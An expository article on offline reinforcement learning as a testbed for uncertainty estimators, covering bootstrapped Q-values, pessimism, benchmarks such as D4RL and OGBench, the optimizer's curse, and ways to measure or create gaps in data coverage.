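# Offline reinforcement learning as a test of uncertainty estimation

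## Offline reinforcement learning and the need to know what the data support

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience, without gathering more during training. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning. Health care is a common example. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that hospitals keep long records of treatments and outcomes, but no clinician would let a partly trained program experiment on patients, so the records may be all it can learn from. No such record covers everything, so the program will eventually have to judge an action that nobody in the record took. It is then very important that the program can tell its judgement is a guess.

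Researchers in a separate field, uncertainty estimation, study that ability. An uncertainty estimator is any procedure that assigns a number to an input or a prediction, meant to be large where the model is likely to be wrong. In *Why so pessimistic?*, a 2021 workshop paper from Google Research, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum noted that researchers in this field "typically use computer vision and NLP tasks as benchmarks" and encouraged them "to use offline RL as an additional testbed", because errors in offline RL accumulate over repeated updates, which does not happen in ordinary supervised learning. They had some evidence from their own offline RL experiments, in which substitutes that needed less computation than a full set of networks had fallen short, despite succeeding on supervised tasks. In the 2022 conference version, they put the request more mildly, as a hope that the work "highlights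 intriguing research questions" for the same community, and widened it to "sequential domains such as offline RL". They did not propose giving up the image and text benchmarks in either version.

### States, actions and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it is in a state s (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action a (a torque on each joint), receives a number r, the reward, and ends up in a next state s′. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(s) is the action it gives in state s. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. One recorded step (s, a, r, s′) is a transition. An offline dataset is a large set of transitions, often about a million,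 that another policy or a person produced.

Many offline methods work by learning Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the discounted reward to expect after taking it in a given state and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With accurate Q-values a good policy is easy to find, because it only has to pick the action with the highest value in each state. The data do not contain these values, since the record shows what happened under somebody else's policy. But Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Training makes use of this. For each transition in the dataset, it moves the network's output for (s, a) towards the target

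r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, a practice known as bootstrapping.

In an invented example, a robot moves through a maze. In one recorded transition, it goes forward along a corridor, gets a reward of 0 and arrives at a junction. The robot always turns left at this junction in the dataset, but the policy being trained turns right. With γ = 0.99, the target for "forward" is 0 + 0.99 × Q(junction, right). The dataset contains the reward and the junction but not the pair (junction, right). The network still returns a value for that pair, as it does for any input of the right shape. Suppose it returns 12, although the right-hand passage is a dead end worth 0. The target is then 11.88, so training overestimates the value of going forward, even though the dataset covers that step. Later updates spread the error to the steps that lead into the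 corridor.

A robot that was free to act would turn right, find the dead end and correct the estimate. In offline training, the error remains because the robot can't try the turn. Training also steers the policy towards whichever action has the highest estimate, so it tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated.

Levine and colleagues point out that while such Q-values are being trained, only the actions can be unfamiliar, because every s′ in a target comes from the recorded data. Once the trained policy runs in the real environment, they add, its actions can also lead it into unfamiliar states.

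### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the distribution that produced the training data covers it poorly or not at all. Turning right at the junction is OOD. The robot's designers would like a warning that no data support the 12, and to get one, they need to measure the right kind of uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A few recorded right turns would remove most of the uncertainty about the passage. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself. For example, in a maze that Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built for *OGBench*, a newer collection of datasets, an agent that steps into a "black hole" comes out of one of several exits at random, and one of the exits is a dead end. A million recorded trips would give a precise estimate of the odds, but the outcome of the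 next trip would still be random. An offline learner needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to avoid the error at the junction. Levine and colleagues state the assumption behind the whole approach, that epistemic uncertainty about Q-values should be substantially larger for OOD actions than for familiar ones. For neural networks this is only an expectation, so each estimator has to be tested to see whether it holds.

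The most common uncertainty estimator is ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among several networks trained on the same task from different random initial weights. The networks should make similar predictions where the data determine the answer. Elsewhere, their predictions differ because they still depend on the initial weights.

An offline learner can then act on that estimate through pessimism, which means choosing actions by a lowered value:

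Q_low(s, a) = mean of the ensemble's Q-values − k × their standard deviation

This is a lower confidence bound, and k ≥ 0 sets how cautious the policy is. (Ghasemipour and colleagues write it equivalently as the mean *plus* β standard deviations, with β ≤ 0.) Levine and colleagues give a more general form that allows any measure of uncertainty in place of the standard deviation.

Suppose that at the junction three networks return 12, 7 and 2 for "right" and 5.2, 5.0 and 4.8 for "left". The means are 7 and 5, so a policy that used only the mean would turn right, into the dead end. The standard deviations are about 4.1 and 0.16. Subtracting one standard deviation (k = 1) lowers the values to about 2.9 and 4.8, and the policy correctly turns left. At k = 0.3 it would still turn right, and the choice changes at about k = 0.5. If all three networks had returned 12 for "right", the standard deviation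 would be zero and no k would lower the value, so pessimism depends on a good uncertainty estimate as well as a sensible k.

Keeping the policy close to the actions in the dataset avoids the whole problem, and in 2021 this was the dominant approach. Ghasemipour and colleagues objected that it amounts to assuming that every unrecorded action ends badly. Levine and colleagues warn that the recorded behaviour, and any policy close to it, may be much worse than the best policy the data would allow. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe uncertainty estimates as a way to relax the constraints where uncertainty is low. This requires a good estimate, because a bad one relaxes them in the wrong places.

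### Estimators on values and estimators on models

The junction example attaches the estimator to the Q-values themselves. Methods that do this are model-free: they learn values and a policy without ever learning how the environment works. Model-based methods first fit a model that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action, which is an ordinary regression problem, and then use it as a stand-in for the environment, either to plan ahead or to generate extra transitions for training. Here the estimator attaches to the model. In the form that Prudencio and colleagues give, the penalty comes off the predicted reward:

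penalised reward = r̂(s, a) − λU(s, a)

where r̂ is the model's reward prediction, U is the uncertainty at that state and action, and λ does the job that k does above. U might be the disagreement among several learned models about where the robot will be one step later.

U measures local uncertainty, which concerns a single prediction step, while the spread of Q-values measures value uncertainty, which concerns the whole future return and so also depends on where the policy leads. In the maze, going forward along the corridor has low local uncertainty because the record contains many such steps, but its value uncertainty can be high because the next move may be the unrecorded right turn. A model-based method accounts for this later uncertainty only when its simulated path reaches the junction and incurs the penalty there. It can also penalize disagreement between the learned models about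 details of the next state that never affect the reward.

### D4RL and its successors

To compare estimators, researchers need shared datasets and a way to run the finished policy. Most of them have used D4RL, a collection that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) introduced in *D4RL*; Ofir Nachum is also one of the three authors of the testbed proposal. Each task in D4RL pairs a fixed dataset for training with a simulator for evaluation. Fu and colleagues chose simulators as a compromise. Real logs would be more realistic, but a new policy takes actions that the log does not contain, so the log alone cannot reliably show how well the policy does. In a simulator it simply runs, and the experimenter adds up the reward. To make tasks comparable, D4RL rescales this return:

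normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

A score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and 100 matches an expert on the task or, in some domains, an estimate of the best possible score.

In the best-known D4RL tasks, three simulated robots called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d have to move forward. Each robot has several datasets, graded by the skill of the policy that generated them. The sizes below are for Hopper in the original release.

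| Grade | Origin of the data | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1,000,000 |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | everything that policy experienced in training up to the medium level | 200,920 |
| medium-expert | equal parts of medium and expert data | 2,000,000 |

Researchers also use a fifth grade of dataset, which contains only expert data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines "medium" as roughly a third of the expert's performance. Datasets with the same name can differ between releases. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) counts 402,000 transitions in the later version of Hopper's medium-replay dataset, about twice the original number. When Fu and colleagues tested the algorithms of the time, scores on the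 medium-expert datasets were about the same as on the medium ones, except on Hopper, even though half of the medium-expert data came from an expert.

The antmaze tasks are harder. A four-legged robot with eight joints must walk through a maze, in one of three sizes, to a goal. It gets a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else. In some datasets the robot walks between random points, and in others between hand-picked points that may not include the test goal. The learner is meant to join fragments of different paths, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. If one recorded path leads from A to B and another from B to C, the data support a route from A to C even if no recorded path covers all of it. Park and colleagues estimate that the longest of these tasks takes at least about 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at that distance has a discounted value of about 0.02 at the start, and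 the estimate there depends on a long chain of bootstrapped targets, any of which can introduce an error like the one at the junction.

Researchers disagree about whether antmaze tests stitching. Park and colleagues say that D4RL's mazes do not, citing a 2024 analysis by Ghugare and colleagues. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since Park and colleagues are mainly concerned with goal stitching, where the learner must combine recorded paths because no single one connects the start to the goal. Still, a high antmaze score does not by itself show that a method joined fragments of recorded paths.

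D4RL's limited coverage of randomness in the environment matters more for uncertainty estimation. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not explore such randomness in depth, and Park and colleagues count no task with random dynamics in antmaze or in D4RL's kitchen tasks. An estimator that confuses aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty could do well on tasks without random dynamics, and no one would notice the error.

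D4RL remains in wide use in 2026, though its original software is no longer maintained. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) call it "still the default offline RL benchmark" and have regenerated most of its tasks on current software as part of a library of 338 datasets. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) used 114 datasets from that library in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. Plain imitation of the recorded actions scores higher on the regenerated ant mazes than on the originals, so an antmaze score means little without the dataset version. Other researchers have switched to OGBench, whose 85 datasets include maze data consisting only of short path fragments or of random exploration. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) uses OGBench on the grounds that the standard D4RL tasks have been saturated since 2024.

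## Why a fixed dataset makes the test informative

Ghasemipour and colleagues based their case for the testbed mainly on one feature of offline RL, the way errors accumulate over repeated updates. The full argument has four parts, and some are stronger than others:

1. An offline learner's errors stay uncorrected, because it never tries the actions that it overvalues.
2. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so it gravitates towards errors that an average test input would miss.
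3. Every estimator gets the same data. In online RL, where the agent gathers its own experience, the estimator can influence what the agent collects.
4. A simulator that researchers withhold during training can supply the true answers afterwards.

### Errors that stay uncorrected

At the maze junction, an unfounded value entered a training target. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this general kind of error extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Missing data are the obvious cause, and the paper gives two others. If the environment is random, a limited dataset may misrepresent the probability of each outcome. Training also gives the most weight to whatever is common in the dataset, which may be rare under the new policy.

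To demonstrate the problem, Fujimoto and colleagues used the simulated robot Hopper and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a Q-network and a policy network side by side, without an uncertainty estimator. One DDPG agent collected data and another learned from them offline. They set this up in three ways:

- **Final buffer:** the collecting agent trained for a million steps, with strong random noise added to its actions for variety. The offline agent then learned from everything it had experienced.
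- **Concurrent:** both agents trained at the same time from the same growing record, but only the collecting agent added to it.
- **Imitation:** an agent that had already finished training supplied a million expert transitions.

The offline agent did much worse than the collecting agent in all three cases. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data and a large gap still appeared in every trial. With expert data, the offline agent failed to learn at all. It soon preferred actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

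Fujimoto and colleagues explain that the same kind of error can even be useful online, because it leads the agent to try unfamiliar actions and collect data on them. An offline agent can't collect new data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar pattern on several Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse offline than both an online learner and the policy that collected the data. The algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates.

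*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) extended the concurrent experiment to 57 Atari games. An "active" agent played and learned, while a "passive" agent with the same architecture trained on identical batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active one. On four of the games, the researchers let the passive agent train on some of its own experience as well. When this made up 10–20% of its training data, the gap between the agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Giving the passive agent a larger stock of the active agent's experience helped much less. This is good evidence that the passive agent mainly lacked data about its own choices.

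The same experiments give less reason to emphasise accumulating errors. In one variant, the passive agent's training targets came only from the active agent's networks, so its own errors could not feed back into them. It no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. In another, both agents started as copies of one trained agent, and the passive copy's play still collapsed even though it learned by plain regression on the recorded returns, without bootstrapping. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it. Much of an uncertainty estimator's task is therefore to recognise bad extrapolation at a single input, which supervised tests also examine.

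Online correction is not guaranteed either. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) found that acting on a mistaken estimate led to its correction when the training targets were the true values, as in a one-step decision problem, but that with bootstrapped targets, visiting a state more often could go along with a larger error there. In the paper's example, a tree of seven states, every trial starts at the root and the rewards are at the leaves. The agent therefore visits each leaf less often than the states above it, although the targets for those states depend on the leaves. The network also treats some states as alike, so an update to one can make the value estimate for another less accurate. As a result, the agent can keep training the upper states towards wrong targets for a long time.

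In these experiments the learner had access to every possible transition, so missing data did not cause the errors. Online and offline learning therefore differ only in degree, and an offline learner can fail for reasons that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty cannot detect.

### What choosing the highest estimate does to errors

An unbiased estimate is too high about as often as it is too low. A policy does not use a typical estimate, however. It uses the highest one, and Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the highest of several unbiased estimates should expect to be disappointed. The proof is short. Let v be an option's true value and v̂ its estimate, "pick" the option with the highest estimate, and "best" the option with the highest true value. Then

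v̂(pick) − v(pick) ≥ v̂(pick) − v(best) ≥ v̂(best) − v(best).

The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the best option's. Its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. That difference is zero on average for the best option because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen option's overestimate is zero or more on average.

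Suppose a robot faces ten actions that the dataset does not contain. All ten are truly worth 0, and the network's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate for an action picked at random averages 0, but the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54. With two actions the highest averages 0.56, and with four it averages 1.03. The 1.54 figure comes from a table by Smith and Winkler, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019).

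Bootstrapping makes this worse. Suppose every reward is 0 and every next state offers ten such actions. The network has no data on them, so its estimates scatter around the values it has currently learned for similar inputs, and not around the truth. If those learned values are already too high by B, the highest estimate averages B + 1.54. With γ = 0.9, the next round of training moves the learned values to 0.9(B + 1.54). Starting from zero, the bias grows to 1.4, then 2.6, then 3.8, and it stops growing where

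B = 0.9(B + 1.54), so B = 0.9 × 1.54 / 0.1 ≈ 13.9.

The learned values end up about 14 too high, although the typical error in each estimate was at most 1. At γ = 0.99, they would be about 152 too high.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the estimates scattered around the true value of 0, the bias would stay at 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.4. Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated errors reduce the effect, and a network's errors on similar actions are probably correlated. The effect also shrinks when some actions are truly much better than others. The example also assumes that the policy chooses an unrecorded action at every step and that the errors are always the same size. However, a robot with continuous joint torques has far more than ten actions to choose from, which would tend to increase the effect.

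The same arithmetic shows why an uncertainty estimator can do well on average and still leave the learned values biased. Suppose there is also an eleventh action, a recorded one whose estimate exactly equals the current learned value. An estimator flags nine of the ten unseen actions and misses one at random, and pessimism rules out every flagged action. The estimator is right on 90% of the unseen actions, but the policy will take the missed one whenever its error is positive. That adds 0.40 per step on average, so the final bias is 0.9 × 0.40 / 0.1, or about 3.6. Catching 90% of the unseen actions has removed only about three quarters of the bias.

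Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) observed this selection in practice in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Many model-based methods generate extra training data by simulating short paths from recorded states. Some states can only be reached on the last step of such a path. Their values enter the targets, but training never updates them, so they can be arbitrarily wrong. The agent appeared to move toward these states because they were the source of the overestimated values. In a D4RL dataset for the two-legged robot Walker2d, the Q-values grew exponentially. Rewards in the simulated paths stayed below 10, but Q-values that large would have required rewards of around 100 million.

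### The same data for every estimator

In online RL, agents often use uncertainty to decide where to explore, so two agents with different estimators soon collect different data. If one gets a higher return, its estimator may have been more accurate, or it may have led the agent somewhere useful by luck.

Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, separated these two effects for a related quantity, the accuracy of a learned model. They compared five model designs on seven simulated control tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. One design predicted only rewards, and the other four also predicted future images. The agent chose actions by planning with the model, so it used no Q-values. In the online comparison, each design collected its own training data. For the offline comparison, the researchers pooled the data from all the designs and trained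 every model on the same 1.25 million samples per task.

The rankings changed. On the walking task, one design came fourth of five online, with an average score of 251 out of a possible 1,000, and first offline, with 731. Offline, a larger error in predicting rewards usually went with a lower score:

| Task | Correlation between reward error and score | Range of scores across the five designs |
|---|---|---|
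| Cheetah, run | −0.98 | 217–503 |
| Reacher, easy | −0.62 | 981–999 |
| Cartpole, swing up | −0.53 | 258–685 |
| Cartpole, balance | +0.86 | 411–978 |
| Finger, spin | −0.47 | 148–373 |
| Ball in cup, catch | +0.58 | 910–996 |
| Walker, walk | −0.61 | 300–731 |

Each correlation is calculated from only five designs. Babaeizadeh and colleagues discount the positive value for the ball-in-cup task because every design scored near the maximum there, so better predictions could hardly help. By the same reasoning, the negative value for the reacher task should not count for much either. Four of the other five tasks show the expected relation, but in cartpole balancing the scores differed widely and the less accurate models did better.

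The relation between reward error and score was much less consistent online. When the researchers varied the size of two of the designs, larger errors went with *higher* scores in ten of the fourteen combinations of design and task. They speculate that some model error can make an agent optimistic about unfamiliar states, so that it explores more and collects better data for later models. They caution that their results do not show that less accurate models explore better in general.

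The study supports the case for a fixed dataset only indirectly, because it measured the models' accuracy, not how well they estimated their own uncertainty. A fixed dataset also doesn't make the conditions fully equal. Models of the environment all train on the same recorded next states and rewards. Q-networks share the recorded transitions too, but each network's targets normally include bootstrapped estimates, so two value-based estimators train towards different targets from the first update.

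### True answers from a withheld simulator

With a simulator, a researcher can check a Q-value directly by putting the simulated robot in a given state, making it take the action in question, letting the policy run from there and adding up the discounted rewards. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, one run gives the answer, apart from rewards too distant to matter. Otherwise the researcher averages over many runs. Fujimoto and colleagues used returns from runs like these to show how far the offline agent's estimates were from what its policy earned. In environments small enough to list every state, researchers can calculate the true values exactly, as Kumar and colleagues did for some of their experiments.

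The simulator can also help researchers find out why a method works. Sims and colleagues took model-based methods that penalise uncertainty about the next state, replaced the learned model with the true simulator, and kept everything else the same. The methods then failed on most of the environments, although performance should have improved if inaccurate models had been the main problem. A perfect model leaves no uncertainty about the next state, so the penalties fell to zero. Those penalties had mostly been compensating for badly estimated values at the ends of the simulated paths.

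The simulator's results are a fair check only if they play no part in training. A researcher who tries several levels of pessimism in the simulator and reports the best one has used information that a hospital, for example, would not have.

### Comparison with image benchmarks

In a typical image test of OOD detection, a classifier trains on one collection of pictures, such as animals. The experimenter then mixes in pictures from a different collection, such as handwritten digits, and checks whether the uncertainty estimates are higher for these. The experimenter knows which pictures are foreign, and every estimator trains on the same pictures. Offline RL also gives every estimator the same training data, which is an advantage over online RL but not over image tests.

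The two tests differ more in where their inputs come from. The experimenter chooses the foreign pictures, and the classifier's mistakes on them affect neither its training nor which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, Ostrovski and colleagues write, the test distribution "is *created* by the very outcome of learning itself". An estimator that fails on one picture in a thousand loses very little in an average score, but if it fails on one action in a thousand, the policy may learn to take that action repeatedly.

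An action missing from the dataset still has a true value, so a researcher with a simulator can measure how wrong the prediction was. A handwritten digit shown to an animal classifier has no correct label, so the image test can only measure whether the estimator detected an unfamiliar input. This difference matters because an unfamiliar action may be harmless, and its predicted value may even be correct. An estimator that only detects novelty could do very well on the image test, but in offline RL it would make the policy avoid good actions needlessly.

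When an estimator fails an image test, the experimenter can see exactly which pictures it failed on. A low return in offline RL is harder to diagnose because it can have many causes besides a poor uncertainty estimate.

### When the learner chooses its own test inputs

The policy's tendency to exploit errors makes the test harder, but it can also make it less fair. The policy depends on the estimator and determines which inputs the estimator matters on, so two estimators trained on the same dataset may be tested on quite different inputs. If one policy goes left at a junction and the other goes right, their returns are weak evidence of which estimator would have been more accurate in the same passage.

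In the Atari experiments, the active and passive agents had the same architecture and trained on identical data, yet after 100 million steps they preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Policies that also use different uncertainty estimators could easily differ as much.

One remedy is a fixed query set, a list of states and actions that the researcher chooses in advance and uses to test every estimator. Ghasemipour and colleagues did something similar in a toy problem where an agent moves along a line from −1 to 1. They deleted all recorded transitions that began or ended in the middle third, then had each version of their ensemble use the remaining data to evaluate the same policy, which always moves 0.1 to the right.

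The drawback is that a policy is no longer searching for the estimator's errors. In the example with ten unseen actions, the estimator would reach its 90% on a query set of randomly chosen actions, and the remaining bias of 3.6 would appear only once a policy could choose the actions.

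## How data coverage is controlled and measured

A fixed query set is most useful when the researcher knows which of its states and actions the data cover. In a small grid world, the researcher can count how often each state-action pair appears in the data. For a robot with continuous joint angles, almost every query is new, so the researcher has to decide how close to the data a query must be to count as covered. The researcher can instead remove some of the data to create a gap in a known location.

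### Counting visits

When there are few states and actions, the simplest measure is N(s, a), the number of times the dataset contains action a in state s. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, turn this count into a penalty. In their simplest setting, with one state and rewards between 0 and 1, they lower an action's average recorded reward by

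b(a) = √( ln(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) )

where A is the number of actions and δ sets the accepted risk that the resulting bounds are wrong. An action that the data never contain gets a penalty of 1.

They show why it helps to subtract a penalty that shrinks as an action gets more trials. In their example, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two actions, and the data contain 100 trials of the best one and a single trial of the other, which happened to give 1. A learner that compares average rewards picks the wrong action, because the averages are 0.5 and 1. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.15 for the best action and 1.48 for the other. Subtracting these penalties leaves about 0.35 and −0.48, so the learner picks the best action.

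Counts only work if states recur exactly, which rules out most robots and anything that works from camera images. They also treat every state-action pair as unrelated to every other, so an untried action gets the full penalty even if the data contain thousands of nearly identical ones. How many visits are enough depends on the environment. If nothing in it is random, one visit is enough to learn the reward and the next state, but at the "black hole" in OGBench's maze, where the next state is random, one visit reveals very little about the odds of each outcome.

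### Comparing a policy's visits with the data

Counts do not take account of where a policy goes. A dataset may lack most of an environment and still cover everything that one particular policy does. The concentrability coefficient measures this. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the data that a pair makes up, and d(s, a) the share of the policy's own visits, where a visit at step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. Rashidinejad and colleagues define the coefficient C of a policy as the smallest number for which

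d(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C for every state and action.

In an invented example with two states, A and B, the agent starts in A. The action "go" takes it to the other state and "stay" leaves it where it is. Under the policy, the agent goes to B at once and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the first step has a weight of 0.1 and all later steps together have a weight of 0.9.

| State and action | Share of the data (μ) | Share of the policy's visits (d) | d / μ |
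|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| A, go | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| B, stay | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| B, go | 0 | 0 | no constraint |

The coefficient is 9, because the policy spends most of its time on a pair that makes up a tenth of the data. On the same dataset, the coefficient is 1/0.60, or about 1.7, for a policy that always stays in A, and infinite for any policy that takes "go" in B. A coefficient of 1 means the data match the policy's own visits exactly.

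Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, when C is clearly above 1, the shortfall of pessimistic learning from the best policy is at most roughly proportional to √(C/N), where N is the size of the dataset. Doubling C therefore doubles the data needed for the same guarantee.

Older theory required a finite coefficient for all policies at once. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this requires adequate coverage of every state and action, while the newer results need coverage only of the best policy. The difference is enormous in a game like Go, where almost any position is reachable by some policy. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that even data spread uniformly over all positions would give a coefficient that grows with the number of positions. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relaxes the requirement further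 by capping d at one over the number of states. In the example, the cap is 0.5, which lowers the coefficient from 9 to 5.

Even when the coefficient for the best policy is infinite, a learner can sometimes do better than the policy that collected the data. Suppose a problem has one state and three actions, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data consist of equal numbers of the second and third. The best action is missing, but a learner can still find the one worth 0.5, while the policy that collected the data averaged 0.25. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, in this one-state setting, a pessimistic learner can compete with any action that the data cover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that when the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. That is true in the worst case, for example if the data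 contain only one action per state, but it is too strong as a general rule.

Calculating the coefficient requires both d and μ. The learner is not given μ and can't measure d without running the policy, but a researcher with a simulator can estimate both in a small environment. For testing uncertainty estimators, the full column of ratios is more useful than its maximum, because the maximum gives the size of the worst gap but not its location. The coefficient also depends only on proportions, so if a researcher discards nine tenths of a large dataset at random, C stays about the same while every count falls to about a tenth.

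### Scoring a whole dataset

Researchers often want one number that does not depend on a policy. Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a state-action coverage score, SACo. It divides the number of different state-action pairs in a dataset by the number in a reference dataset of the same size:

SACo = unique pairs in the dataset / unique pairs in the reference

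"A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning" measures coverage with SACo, the number of unique state-action pairs in a dataset divided by the number in a reference dataset. The reference is the replay dataset, which contains everything an online agent experienced while it learned. The study used policies from random to expert to make 150 datasets in six environments without randomness, and trained nine algorithms on each dataset. Ordinary Q-learning methods needed a high SACo to find a good policy. Methods that keep the policy close to the data also did well with a low SACo if the recorded behaviour was good.

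Their published counts show that random behaviour does not guarantee wide coverage. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the random datasets contain about 3,260 different pairs on average, the expert ones about 3,400 and the replay ones about 12,500. A random policy almost never repeats an action for long enough to get the car far up the slope. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) similarly notes that a random policy covers the actions very well, but only in the states it can reach.

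Dividing by the replay dataset's count also causes problems. Schweighofer and colleagues assumed that the replay data would be the most diverse, but in a small grid world with lava, the random datasets contain about a third more unique state-action pairs, so their SACo is about 1.35. The replay count can also vary between runs. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, two random datasets have similar numbers of unique pairs (15,915 and 16,459), but their SACo values are 0.29 and 0.18 because one run's replay dataset happened to be much more varied than the other's.

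SACo also gives the same weight to a state-action pair on the best route as to one that no sensible policy would visit. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies offline RL to factory scheduling, therefore adds a separate measure of how densely the data lie around the states that a good policy visits.

### Distance and density in continuous spaces

When states are lists of real numbers, they almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. One remedy is to divide each dimension into bins and count the occupied cells. Schweighofer and colleagues did this for D4RL's walking robots, using the same bins for every dataset of a given robot.

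The result depends on the width of the bins. Hopper has 11 state dimensions and 3 action dimensions, so ten bins per dimension give 10¹⁴ cells, and a million transitions can occupy at most one in a hundred million of them. Two bins per dimension give 16,384 cells, which the same data could in principle fill. SACo loses its meaning at both extremes, because every dataset of the same size scores 1 if the bins are so fine that each transition has its own cell, or so coarse that all transitions share one.

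Another remedy is to measure the distance from a query to the nearest recorded pair. This avoids the bins but requires a definition of distance, and even the choice of units can change the result. Suppose a robot's state consists of a position and a joint angle, and the query is 2.0 m and 10°. One recorded state is 2.1 m and 10°, and another is 2.0 m and 12°. The first is nearer if angles are measured in degrees, at a distance of 0.1 against 2, but converting to radians reduces the second distance to about 0.035 and makes that state nearer. If "covered" means within 0.05 of the data, the query is therefore covered in radians but not in degrees.

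Dividing each dimension by its spread in the data removes the problem of units, but it does not determine which differences matter. A difference of two degrees may separate a stable stance from a fall, or it may have no effect. In a maze, two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close in a straight line, but the robot may need hundreds of steps to get from one to the other. Schweighofer and colleagues considered a measure of exploration based on distance but found the notion hard to define in advance.

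Density estimates measure how much data lies around a query, rather than only the distance to its nearest neighbour. They can distinguish an isolated recorded point from a crowded region, but they still depend on the chosen distance measure and also require a choice of radius. They become unreliable as the number of dimensions grows, because the data become sparse almost everywhere.

A state-action pair missing from the dataset can still belong to the distribution that produced the data, as Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021) note in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In a continuous space this is true of nearly every ordinary query, so a test that labelled all unseen pairs as out-of-distribution would be meaningless.

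### Gaps made on purpose

Researchers can avoid some of these choices by creating the gap themselves. They can delete a region of states, withhold an action, thin the data, or change the policy that collects them.

Wu and colleagues deleted regions of the data from LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They took the last 100,000 transitions from the training of an expert agent, which covered the screen fairly completely. They then made two reduced datasets, one without observations from the upper half of the screen and one without those from the left half, and trained a learner on each. They estimated uncertainty with dropout, repeatedly switching off random parts of the network and measuring the spread of its Q-values. To make the effect of OOD inputs larger, they left out the part of their algorithm that keeps the policy close to the data.

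Wu and colleagues then mapped the estimated uncertainty at each position. It was higher where data were sparse, especially in the half where they had removed the data. A working estimator should produce this pattern, but the evidence is only visual. They did not score the maps, compare them with another estimator's, or check whether the Q-values were less accurate in that half.

It is also hard to change where data is missing without changing how much remains. The learner trained without the upper half had 76,112 transitions, while the one trained without the left half had only 21,038. The left-hand cut was at a horizontal displacement of 0.1, slightly to the right of the goal, so it probably also removed the heavily visited column above the landing site.

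A map of uncertainty by position must also assign values to the other state variables. Wu and colleagues used the lander's average speed, which is faster than it normally flies near the ground. The data can therefore cover a position at the bottom of the map without covering the full state plotted there. They warn readers to compare uncertainty on the left-half map horizontally, not vertically. The upper-half map was meant to show a vertical comparison, so it has the same problem if it used the same speeds.

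If a researcher deletes only the transitions that start in a region, the region's states can still be the next states of other transitions, and their untrained values then enter the training targets. Ghasemipour and colleagues avoided this in their toy problem by also deleting the transitions that ended in the region.

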